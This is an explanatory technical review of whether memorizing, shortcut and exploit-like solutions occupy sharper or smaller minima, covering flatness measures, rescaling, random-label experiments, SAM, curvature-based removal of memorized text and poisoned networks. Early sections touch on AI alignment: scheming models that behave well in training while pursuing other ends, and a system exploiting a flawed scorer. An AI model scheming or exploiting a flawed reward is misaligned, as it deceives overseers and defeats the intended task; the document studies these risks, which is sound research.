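# Whether memorizing and exploit-like solutions sit in sharper minima than generalizing ones

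## The claim, and how sharpness and volume are measured

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the training loss, which measures how badly the network fits its training data. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the same data almost perfectly but can behave very differently on new inputs. One setting may follow the rule that the designers intended the network to learn. Another may amount to a stored list of the training examples, and others depend on a cue or a flaw that the designers never noticed.

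Each point in parameter space is one complete setting of the weights. The loss landscape gives every point a height equal to its training loss on one fixed dataset. A minimum is a point where the loss is at or near its lowest. It is sharp if the loss rises steeply as soon as the weights move, and flat if the loss stays low for some distance around it. According to the flat minima hypothesis, flatter minima generalize better, meaning they give better results on examples outside the training set. The volume hypothesis is that training finds generalizing solutions because they fill more of parameter space.

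### The protection argument

Neither hypothesis mentions loopholes, but together they suggest that ordinary training comes with some protection against them:

1. Unintended solutions occupy less volume in parameter space than solutions that follow the intended rule.
2. Training ends in a low-loss region with a probability roughly proportional to the region's volume.
3. So training seldom ends in an unintended solution, even where one would fit the data just as well.

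Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) argue in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* that good minima lie in wide basins and bad ones in narrow basins, so even a random search would be more likely to land in a good one. They had found that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which changes the weights using small batches of data, does not end in bad minima even though some lie close to its path.

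Wu, Zhu and E (2017) gave an earlier version in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*. They trained two image classifiers from four kinds of random starting weights, with six runs for each kind. Test accuracy was near 99% on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and between 79% and 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. No kind of starting point led to a bad minimum, so they inferred that the basins of bad minima have almost no volume compared with the basins of good ones. Their "basin" is a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to a given minimum. Saying that most starting points lie in the basins of good minima therefore nearly restates that training usually finds good minima. The argument has more content if "volume" means the size of the low-loss region around a minimum, because researchers can measure that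 without first knowing where training ends.

The idea entered the debate about AI alignment through an essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The essay disputes the argument that training will produce schemers, AI systems that behave well in training while planning to pursue other ends, simply because so many different goals are compatible with good behaviour in training. It applies the same reasoning to four-digit addition. About 10^430,096,561 different functions agree with a training set of 992 addition problems, and almost all of them give wrong answers on the remaining problems. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect a network trained on those problems to fail on new ones, but such networks generalize. A natural fix is to count each function in proportion to the volume of weights that produce it, instead of counting every function once, but this does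 not by itself show which functions have large volumes.

In a comment exchange under the post *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, one side argued that training processes are not adversaries, since nothing in them is "thinking back". A reader agreed, but replied that training is still a search through possible programs for one that scores well. Even a neutral search finds loopholes if they are easy to find, and the protection argument is a reason to think they are not.

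The second premise has stronger and weaker versions. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe a strong version, in which the chance of ending at a given point depends only on the distribution of starting weights and the loss at that point. They think this is likely false for real networks, and prefer a version in which volume governs only the choice between separate basins. Definitions of volume also differ. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, mean the total volume of all the weight settings that fit the training data and generalize well, while others mean the volume around a single minimum. Tests of the total-volume version have so far given conflicting results. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that many small minima can together have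 more volume than one large one. Finding that one loophole is narrower than one good solution therefore doesn't show which kind has more volume in total.

### Four kinds of unintended solution

"Unintended" covers several different situations, and the first premise is not equally plausible in all of them.

Suppose someone randomly shuffles the labels in a collection of photographs, so that the labels have no relation to the pictures and there is no rule to learn. Any network that fits these labels is a memorizing solution, meaning that it fits the training examples individually and gains little accuracy on new ones.

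If only one label in ten is wrong, a network can learn the intended rule and add exceptions for the bad labels. The rule alone has a higher training loss than the rule plus exceptions, because it disagrees with a tenth of the data.

A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts the label in training but that the designers didn't intend the network to use. If every training photograph of a cow shows grass and no other photograph does, a grass detector fits the data as well as a cow detector. A network that detects grass doesn't need to memorize individual photographs, because it has learned a rule, possibly a simpler one than the designers wanted.

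Lastly, an exploit-like solution is a network that scores well by taking advantage of a flaw in the score itself. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes an imaginary hospital system that asks a language model for many plans for an operation, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might pick one in which the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. This search is over plans rather than weights, but a reward used in training can have the same kind of flaw.

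Volume can decide only between solutions that fit the training signal about equally well, as a cow detector and a grass detector may. When some labels are wrong, memorizing the exceptions lowers the loss, and an exploit may well earn more reward than the intended behavior. In those cases training directly favors the unintended solution, and any protection would have to come from the difficulty of reaching it.

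### Three ways to measure sharpness

Near a minimum, the shape of the loss depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. A step of length r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr². The most common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction.

Sharpness can also be measured by moving the weights and seeing how far the loss rises. With small random shifts, the average rise is proportional to the sum of all the eigenvalues. With the worst shift inside a small neighbourhood, the rise depends mainly on the largest eigenvalue. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) used the worst case in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks on speech and image data, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. Networks trained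 either way fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the large-batch networks' test accuracy was between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points lower than that of the small-batch networks. Their sharpness was also higher, by factors ranging from about 9 to more than 200.

This result did much to revive interest in flat minima, but the networks it compared differed fairly little in quality. The worse network in each pair had still learned most of what the better one had. Wu and colleagues objected that earlier work compared good solutions with slightly better ones, when the puzzle was why training avoids solutions no better than guessing.

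Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the worst-case measure into a training method, known as SAM. Write L(w) for the training loss at weights w. Ordinary training lowers L(w). SAM lowers the largest value of L(w + ε) over all shifts ε of length at most ρ, where ρ is a small radius that the user sets. This quantity is the sum of two parts:

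max L(w + ε) = L(w) + [max L(w + ε) − L(w)]

The part in square brackets is the sharpness, so the method reduces both loss and sharpness. Finding the worst shift exactly would take too much computation, so each step of SAM approximates it by moving the weights a distance ρ uphill along the gradient. SAM then computes the gradient again at the shifted point and uses it to update the original weights. On CIFAR-10, SAM cut the test error of one standard image network from 2.2% to 1.6%. If unintended solutions are sharper, SAM should steer away from them more strongly than plain SGD does, which makes it useful for testing the claim.

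Basin volume is the size of the low-loss region around a minimum. Researchers usually measure only the part they can reach by moving in a straight line from the minimum before the loss crosses some cutoff. Huang and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.1 and estimated the volume from the distances to it along random directions. If the loss around a minimum is quadratic, the half-width of the region in a direction with Hessian eigenvalue λ is √(2c/λ), where c is the height of the cutoff above the minimum. The volume is proportional to the product of these half-widths.

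The largest eigenvalue and the volume can therefore disagree greatly. Suppose one minimum in a 1,000-dimensional space has one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 1, while at another all 1,000 eigenvalues are 2. The first is fifty times sharper by largest eigenvalue, yet its basin is more than 10^149 times larger because it is slightly wider in all the other directions. Real minima can have a shape somewhat like the first. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply in only a small share of directions, about 5% in their example. The protection argument depends on volume, and a high top eigenvalue is weak evidence about volume.

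### Why small differences in width become enormous

In n dimensions, volume grows as the nth power of width. Doubling the side of a square multiplies its area by four, and doubling the side of a cube multiplies its volume by eight. In a network with a million weights, a basin whose radius is 1% larger in every direction has a volume 1.01^1,000,000 times larger, or about 10^4321. Huang and colleagues used this to explain how basins that look only moderately different in plots could have vastly different chances of being found during training.

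The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the huge ratios in this literature. A ratio of 10^4321 corresponds to a 1% difference in radius, so a 1% error in measuring the radius would be enough to create or erase it. The arithmetic also makes the second premise a very strong assumption. If the odds strictly followed volume, a 1% difference in width would determine where training ends, unless the narrower solutions were numerous enough to make up the difference.

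### Volume as description length

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, from the 1990s, uses the theory of data compression to give a reason to expect volume and generalization to go together. Weights at a flat minimum can be written down roughly, so they take fewer bits than weights at a sharp minimum, where a small rounding error would ruin the fit. Under the principle of minimum description length, which favours the model that gives the shortest total description of model and data, the network that takes fewer bits should generalize better.

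They made this exact with a box. Around an acceptable setting of the weights, they drew the largest box within which the training error stayed tolerable, with half-width Δwᵢ for weight i. The number of bits needed to describe the weights is then, up to a constant,

B = Σ −log₂ Δwᵢ

Halving the tolerance of one weight adds one bit, so halving it for every weight in a million-weight network adds a million bits and divides the volume of the box by 2^1,000,000. Their algorithm minimized the sum of the training error and B.

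Scherlis and Belrose measure a region's volume by the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would fall inside it. They define the network's information content as the negative logarithm of that probability. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability of drawing a network with nearly the same outputs at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which gives an information content of roughly 1.2 billion bits.

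On this reading, we can estimate how much memorizing should shrink a basin. A list of 14,000 random yes-or-no labels contains 14,000 bits, and no rule can shorten it. Reducing the radius of a million-weight network's basin by about 1% reduces its volume by a factor of 10^4321, or about 14,355 bits, which could in principle account for storing all those labels. Memorizing should therefore make a basin smaller, but the shrinkage may be hard to see in any one direction.

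Random labels and lists of exceptions fit this account well because the model has to store the information they carry. Shortcut cues don't fit it well, because detecting grass, for example, may take fewer bits to encode than detecting a cow. If so, the description-length argument implies that the grass detector occupies the larger region. For exploits, the answer depends on whether the flaw is simple or elaborate. Under the theory, solutions that a given architecture can encode in fewer bits occupy larger regions, whether or not the designers intended them.

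### The rescaling objection

Many networks use rectified units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that in such a network, multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights of the next layer by α changes the measured sharpness but not the output for any input. Later studies have had to deal with this problem.

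The smallest example is a network with two weights. It multiplies its input by w₁, applies a ReLU, and multiplies the result by w₂. The only training example has input 1 and target output 1. For positive weights the squared loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. At any such point the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). The network computes the same function at both points and so generalizes identically, but the second point looks about fifty times sharper.

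Dinh and colleagues proved in general that, for rectified networks, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. Volume has a different problem, which is that it can be infinite. In the example, the low-loss region is a strip that follows the curve w₁w₂ = 1 forever, and its total area is infinite even though the strip keeps getting thinner. Dinh and colleagues showed that the low-loss region around every minimum of a rectified network with one hidden layer also has infinite volume, provided neither layer is all zeros, so the volume of the full connected region can't be used to rank minima.

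Restricting the region to what straight lines can reach makes its volume less sensitive to rescaling. In the two-weight example, the restricted area is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and Fan and colleagues take such cases as a sign that basin volume is more robust than other measures. But the areas match only because the two layers have the same number of weights. If the first layer has 1,000 weights and the second has 100, doubling every weight in the first and halving every weight in the second multiplies the volume by 2^900.

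The usual reply is to measure shifts relative to the size of the weights. If both weights in the example grow by 1%, their product becomes 1.0201 at either point and the loss rises by the same amount. Huang and colleagues used one such scheme, filter normalization, which rescales each filter (a group of weights that together detect one pattern) to a standard length before comparing minima. Scherlis and Belrose weight the volume by the distribution of starting weights, which keeps it finite and makes very distant points count for little. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is part of a line of work on measures that, by construction, do not change under rescaling. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) noted that other rescalings, such as those of single neurons, could still change the measures then in use.

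The rescaling objection shows that raw sharpness is not a property of the function a network computes. It is weaker against comparisons between networks trained by the same procedure from similar starting weights, since nobody has rescaled those by hand. Dinh and colleagues themselves acknowledged that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalized better had tended to be flatter.

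### One landscape or two

A loss landscape depends on the dataset, so changing the labels changes the loss throughout the landscape and moves the minima. Studies that report that memorizing solutions are sharper may therefore be comparing minima within one landscape or minima from landscapes with different labels.

Suppose a researcher trains one network on correct labels and another on random labels, measures the sharpness of each on its own training data, and finds that the second is sharper. This result is informative about how memorizing affects sharpness, but it does not show what keeps the first network from memorizing. The network that learned random labels has a high loss on the correct labels, so it is not a minimum of that loss, and training on correct labels would avoid it whatever its volume.

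The comparison directly relevant to the protection argument is between two networks that fit the same training set, with both measured on that set. Keskar and colleagues compared small-batch and large-batch networks this way. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary networks with poisoned ones, which they had trained to fit the training set but get other examples of the same kind wrong. The networks can be trained on different data as long as they are measured on the same data. Fan and colleagues trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, then placed all three in the loss landscape of the 1% sample, where each counts as a minimum. Only the network trained on 100% of MNIST counts as a minimum in the landscape of the full dataset.

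If engineers repair a flawed reward and train a second model on the repaired version, the two models come from different landscapes, so researchers cannot use a difference in sharpness between them to tell which solution the flawed reward would have favoured. To find that out, they would have to measure the sharpness of both models under the flawed reward, and both models would have to score well under it.

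## Networks trained on random or partly wrong labels

### Labels with no rule behind them

When labels are random, a network can fit them only by memorizing. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and trained several standard image networks on them without changing the training settings. An Inception network with 1.65 million weights fitted all 50,000 random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes gives, compared with 85.75% for the same network trained on the true labels.

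Random labels weren't much harder to fit than true ones. The loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels with no retuning. With the usual regularizers, which are meant to discourage overfitting, it still fitted about 90%. The one failure Zhang and colleagues reported was AlexNet, an older network, which could not fit random CIFAR-10 labels once they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

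So SGD reaches memorizing solutions when nothing better fits the data, whatever the loss looks like around them. This is compatible with the protection argument, which is about the choice between solutions that fit the same data equally well. A narrow basin may be less likely to be chosen when there is a larger one, but its narrowness doesn't prevent SGD from reaching it.

Under the description-length account, a network that memorizes random labels need not sit in a much narrower basin. Each random label among ten classes carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so all 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of the network's 1.65 million weights. A basin about 7% narrower in every direction would account for that much information.

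### Measurements of flatness and sharpness

Researchers have measured differences much larger than 7%. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning IIb*, trained networks on true and random labels, then moved the weights away from each minimum in a random direction until the training loss had changed by 0.05. They repeated this for many directions and averaged the distances. On MNIST the average distance was 45.4 with true labels and 6.9 with random labels. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 17.0 and 5.7. When they moved only the top layer's weights, the CIFAR-10 gap was smaller, 19.5 against 12.1.

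These distances are in raw weight units, so the rescaling objection applies. Average distance is also a poor guide to volume, because in a space with a million dimensions the volume depends mostly on the few directions where the region extends furthest. Still, a factor of three to seven is large, and the difference had the same sign on both datasets.

Results for worst-case sharpness were less consistent. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) trained a VGG network, another standard image classifier, on subsets of CIFAR-10 with true or random labels, reaching zero training error each time. They then searched for the change in weights that raised the loss most, with each weight w moving by no more than 0.0005(|w| + 1). The random-label networks were sharper than the true-label ones on the larger subsets, as the flat minima hypothesis suggests.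 On the smaller subsets they were less sharp, even though they had learned nothing that carried over to new images.

Neyshabur and colleagues argued that sharpness is only half of the relevant quantity. Their argument uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee about how a network will do on new examples. Suppose we add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, the noisy network satisfies

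expected loss on new examples ≤ training loss + expected sharpness + 4√[(‖w‖²/2σ² + ln(2m/δ))/m]

The expected sharpness is the average amount by which the noise raises the training loss. The term ‖w‖²/2σ² compares the size of the weights with the size of the noise, and is roughly the length of a description of the weights to within that noise. More noise makes the description shorter but raises the expected sharpness. A network has a good guarantee only if its training loss rises little under noise that is large relative to its weights.

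The random-label networks did worse by this combined standard. At the same expected sharpness, for example 0.05, they had a higher norm term than the networks trained on true labels, and the gap widened as the training set grew. We would expect this if each random label has to be stored in the weights separately, while a network that has already learned a rule can fit another correctly labelled picture with little increase in the norm. Several measures based only on the size of the weights, divided by the margin by which the network favours the correct label, showed the same pattern.

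*Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) looks at the whole spectrum of curvature instead of a single number. Its small experiment used 10,000 MNIST images and a network with 7,154 weights.

*Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* reports the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, a close relative of the Hessian. They dropped quickly to small values with true labels, but barely declined with random labels or random images. How quickly the eigenvalues decline bears more directly on a minimum's volume than the top eigenvalue does. However, the network was very small for the task. Ten thousand random digit labels contain about 33,000 bits, more than four per weight, so there were hardly any weights to spare. A network with millions of weights might leave many directions free.

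### What changing the labels changes

Nearly all of these measurements compare minima from different landscapes, because the researchers measured each network on its own labels. The results are good evidence that storing arbitrary labels makes a minimum narrower, but not that narrowness keeps a network from memorizing when the labels are true. Neyshabur and colleagues also compared networks within one landscape. These networks all fitted the same 10,000 correctly labelled images but had also learned different numbers of randomly labelled ones. Sharpness alone again predicted test error poorly.

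Labels can also affect sharpness for reasons unrelated to memorizing. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, worked out the curvature of linear networks, which have no rectified units or other nonlinearities. For a network with L layers that fits its labels exactly, and under idealized assumptions about the inputs and the balance between layers, the largest eigenvalue is

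λ = L · a^(1/L) · p^(1 − 1/L)

where a depends on the size of the inputs and p is the share of examples in the largest class. With two layers, raising p from 10% to 40% doubles the sharpness, even though a dataset dominated by one class is, if anything, easier to learn. Shuffling the labels leaves the class shares alone, so this particular effect drops out of the comparisons above. It would matter in a dataset where the wrong labels pile up in one class. When Singh and colleagues used raw images instead of idealized inputs, the relation between class shares and sharpness became inconsistent, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a correction.

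### The rank of the weights

Recent studies have also looked for signs of memorization in the weights. A layer's weight matrix has low effective rank if a few directions account for most of its effect. Such a matrix takes fewer numbers to describe, so on the description-length account we might expect networks that learn a rule to have lower effective rank than networks that memorize.

In the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, which includes experiments first published in 2024, Yunis (2026) found that networks' middle layers ended with higher rank under random labels than under true ones. This held for a simple fully connected network, a VGG network and an LSTM (a recurrent network) trained on speech. The contrast was weaker in the VGG network, and the LSTM never quite fitted its random labels.

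However, the result depends on the layer. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, measured effective rank on a scale where 1 means all directions matter equally. In a dense layer of a CIFAR-10 network, it was 0.69 with true labels and 0.93 with shuffled ones, in line with the thesis. In the input layer of an MNIST network, it was instead higher with true labels (0.61) than with shuffled ones (0.47). A single layer's rank is therefore not a general sign of memorizing.

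Loftus had more success with the tail index, which describes how strongly a layer's largest eigenvalues stand out from the rest. (These are eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weights, not of the Hessian.) Loftus trained MNIST networks at 21 levels of label noise, from no random labels to all random, with three runs at each level. The tail index of one middle layer predicted 98.4% of the variation in test accuracy, while the best measure based on the size of the weights predicted 14.9%. But when Loftus kept the labels clean and varied the network size and training settings, the tail index predicted only 16.7% of the variation, slightly less than the overall size of the weights did. This was partly because all of those networks were fairly good, with accuracies between 91.1% and 98.6%. Even so, a measure can be excellent at detecting corrupted data and still be nearly useless for choosing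 among networks trained on the same data, which is what the protection argument needs it to do.

### Wrong labels among right ones

In practice, only some labels are wrong. Zhang, Bengio and their coauthors also varied the share of CIFAR-10 labels they randomized, from none to all. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, while their test error rose steadily toward 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate levels, the networks learned the pattern in the correct labels and memorized the wrong ones.

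If the exceptions make a minimum sharper, SAM, which penalizes sharpness during training, should be less prone than plain SGD to learn them. Early results seemed to support this strongly. Foret and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, with 20% to 80% of the training labels wrong, SAM beat every earlier method designed for label noise except MentorMix. *ASAM* (2021), which introduced a variant of SAM, includes a side-by-side comparison with SGD on a different network. The table gives test accuracy on correctly labelled images.

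| Wrong training labels | SGD, in *ASAM* | SAM, in *ASAM* | SAM, in Foret and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5% | 94.8% | – |
| 20% | 91.3% | 92.9% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 87.7% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| 60% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 68.4% | 69.9% | 77.9% |

SAM's advantage over SGD grew from 0.3 points with clean labels to about 4 points with 60% wrong labels, then shrank at 80%. The figures from *ASAM* are the highest accuracy each network reached.

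Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, pointed out that with noisy labels, test accuracy peaks partway through training, long before the loss settles. Networks tend to fit the correctly labelled examples first, and accuracy on new images falls later as they fit the mislabelled ones. SAM's large gain is in peak accuracy. At the peak, a network hasn't yet fitted most of the wrong labels, so it isn't at a minimum of the training loss. The flatness of the minimum where training would eventually end therefore can't explain why the network does well at the peak.

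To find out what does explain it, they split SAM's effect in two. The gradient for a single example is the product of two factors: how wrong the output is, and how the output responds to each weight. The second factor is the network's Jacobian. SAM computes the gradient at shifted weights, which changes both factors, so Baek and colleagues built one version that shifts only the error factor and another that shifts only the Jacobian. They compared these on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, using a form of SAM that computes a separate shift for each example. The best test accuracies were:

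| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
| SAM, error factor only | 54.13% |
| SGD with a penalty on the last layer | 60.8% |
| SAM, Jacobian only | 69.17% |
| Full SAM | 69.47% |

Almost all of the benefit came through the Jacobian. They showed that in a two-layer linear network, this part of SAM acts approximately like a penalty on the last layer's weights and on the activations that feed into it. Adding such a penalty to plain SGD recovered about half of SAM's advantage (third row of the table). They suggest that the penalty works by keeping the network's outputs small. The loss on correctly labelled examples then never gets close to zero, so those examples keep influencing the weights, while the loss on each wrongly labelled example stays below a ceiling.

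*Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) proposes another mechanism, in which SAM shrinks parts of the gradient that would otherwise help the network fit wrong labels. Removing this effect made SAM less robust, and exaggerating it made the network fit wrong labels even less. The two accounts differ in their details, but both explain SAM's success by what happens during training, without requiring the memorizing minimum to be sharper.

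SAM's results therefore provide little evidence for the protection argument, but they suggest a different kind of protection. Both SGD and SAM learn the common pattern before the exceptions, and SAM lengthens the period in between. This protection comes from the order of learning, and it ends if training continues long enough.

Wrong labels may not even push SGD in a consistent direction. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*

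 is the title of a 2026 paper with a model simple enough to solve exactly, and its answer is that the outcome depends on the noise. If the label noise is equally strong in every output, linear networks trained with SGD end at the flattest solution available. If the noise is stronger in some outputs than in others, SGD moves toward sharper solutions, and the sharpness grows as the noise becomes more uneven. Mistakes in real datasets are usually uneven, since people are more likely to mislabel a cat as a dog than as a truck.

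### Single memorized examples

A network that is mostly right may still have memorized a few examples. To find them, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, 2023) measured how sharply the loss on each training image curves as its pixels change, averaged over all of training. They tested the method by giving between 1% and 10% of the images wrong labels, training a network until it had memorized those labels, and ranking all the images by curvature.

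On MNIST, a wrongly labelled image had higher curvature than a correctly labelled one at least 99.9% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the figure fell from 97.4% with 1% wrong labels to 92.9% with 10%, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 90.9% to 84.3%. The curvature scores also agreed fairly well with an independent measure of memorization, which compares a network's prediction for an image with the predictions of networks trained without that image. That measure required thousands of training runs, while the method of Garg and colleagues required one. Their method also found mistakes in the original datasets. Of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature, 45 belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels.

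This is curvature with respect to the input, whereas sharpness is curvature with respect to the weights. For a single example the two are closely related. Suppose the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the input by a small amount d has exactly the same effect on this example as leaving the input alone and changing the weights by

ΔW = W d xᵀ / ‖x‖²

If the loss on an image x curves sharply when its pixels change, it also curves sharply in some direction in weight space, but that direction depends on x. The same weight change affects another image y in proportion to the overlap xᵀy, and has no effect when the overlap is zero. High curvature on one example is therefore weak evidence of high curvature in the training loss, which is an average over all the examples.

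*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that, in networks that generate images, a split between the loss curvature on training images and on held-out images marked the point in training when the model began to memorize. The curvature for an individual image, however, did not reflect how often the model copied it.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, explained how averaging the loss over training examples can make the weight directions that store memorized examples flatter than the directions that many examples share. For instance, if the loss on one memorized example in a training set of a million has a curvature of 10,000 in a direction that affects no other example, the training loss has a curvature of 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 in that direction. If a mechanism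 that every example uses depends on another direction, and the loss on each example has a curvature of 1 there, the training loss also has a curvature of 1, making it a hundred times sharper in the shared direction.

This helps reconcile the earlier results. If a network memorizes all million examples in this way, the training loss has a million directions with curvature 0.01 each. No single direction stands out, but their curvatures add up to 10,000. This pattern resembles the long, level spectrum of the small MNIST network trained on random labels. A few memorized examples in a network that mostly follows a rule would hardly affect the largest eigenvalue. They would still reduce the volume of the minimum somewhat, because a direction with curvature 0.01 is narrower than one the network doesn't use.

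Baek and colleagues note that SAM improves little or not at all over SGD when it computes one shift for a large batch, and improves most when it computes a separate shift for each example. This may be partly because a shift chosen to raise the average loss mostly misses directions that matter to only one example.

### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues tested their account by deleting weights from OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training text. They collected passages that the model had memorized, meaning that when given 64 tokens (words or parts of words), it produced the next 48 exactly. Computing the full Hessian is impossible for a model this large, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix, K-FAC combines the covariance of the layer's inputs with the covariance of the gradients at its output. This splits the matrix into components, each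 with an estimated curvature averaged over a large sample of text.

Memorized passages activated the flatter components more strongly than ordinary text did. At the input to one late layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text, while the 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. The researchers then edited three late layers, keeping the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and setting the rest to zero.

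Exact recitation of the memorized passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, which had played no part in designing the edit, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that learns from examples of what to forget did about as well on the first set but still left the model reciting 60% of the quotations. The edit also did some general damage. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

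| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached the final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the rarest kind, the names of companies' chief executives, dropped by 78%.

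The same edit worked on an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with 10% random labels. Before the edit, the network gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6% of the mislabelled images and the correct label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the correct label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned the rule well enough to classify most of the mislabelled images correctly, and had stored the wrong labels in a part of the weights that the researchers could largely remove.

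There are reasons to be cautious about the role of curvature. A simpler edit that used the singular values of the weight matrices instead of curvature reduced recitation in the language model almost as much, to 3.0% on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations. It did less well on the image classifier, where accuracy on new images rose only to 67.8%. The researchers also used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit, and they expect that some memories would return with further training.

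It is also unclear why arithmetic suffered. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may have a precise general method for adding that relies on directions few other tasks use. In the second case, the edit removed a real skill along with the memories. A direction seems to be flat on average when few examples depend on it, which is true of directions used for rare skills and rare facts as well as for memorized text. Many examples would depend on a shortcut cue or an exploit that works on most of the training data, so this method would probably leave it in place.

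## Networks deliberately trained to fail on new data

Ordinary training rarely produces a network that fits correctly labelled training data but fails on new examples. Researchers therefore make such networks deliberately, by also training them to give wrong answers on other examples of the same kind. They can then compare such a network with an ordinary one in the same loss landscape, so these experiments are the strongest evidence that solutions that generalize badly sit in sharper minima.

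### The poisoned loss

Huang and colleagues trained their poisoned networks on a loss with two terms:

L(w) = (1 − β) · mean over the training set of [−log p] + β · mean over the poison set of [−log(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to an example's correct label. The first mean is the ordinary training loss, which is zero when p is 1 for every training example. The poison set consists of more examples from the same source, and the second mean is zero when p is 0 for all of them. A poison example with p = 0.99 contributes −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 to the second mean, while one with p = 0.1 contributes about 0.1. The second mean does not depend on which wrong labels the network favors. The poison factor β is the share of each training batch that comes from the poison set.

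A network with enough weights can bring both means close to zero. Huang and colleagues then looked at the network in the landscape of the first term alone, where it is as good a minimum as a normally trained network.

They tried this on the swiss roll, a toy task in which two classes of points on a plane wind around each other in a spiral. They trained a network with SGD, saved its weights after every tenth pass through the data, and started poisoned training from each saved point. Near each point they found a minimum with near-perfect training accuracy but a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. SGD without poisoning eventually reached a test accuracy of 98.5%. Bad minima were therefore close to SGD's path throughout training, but the network ended up in one only when trained with the second term.

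Plots of the decision boundary, the line where the network switches from one class to the other, suggest why the bad minima are fragile. The good network's boundary stays well away from the training points, while the poisoned network's passes close to nearly all of them and leaves many in small regions surrounded by the other class. A slight change in the weights moves the boundary and puts nearby points on the wrong side.

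### From distances to a volume

To estimate the size of a basin, Huang and colleagues:

1. Drew a random direction in parameter space, with every direction equally likely.
2. Moved the weights from the minimum in that direction until the training loss reached 0.1, and recorded the distance r.
3. Did this for 3,000 directions and averaged rⁿ, where n is the number of weights.
4. Multiplied the average by the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, which is π^(n/2)/Γ(1 + n/2). (Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.)

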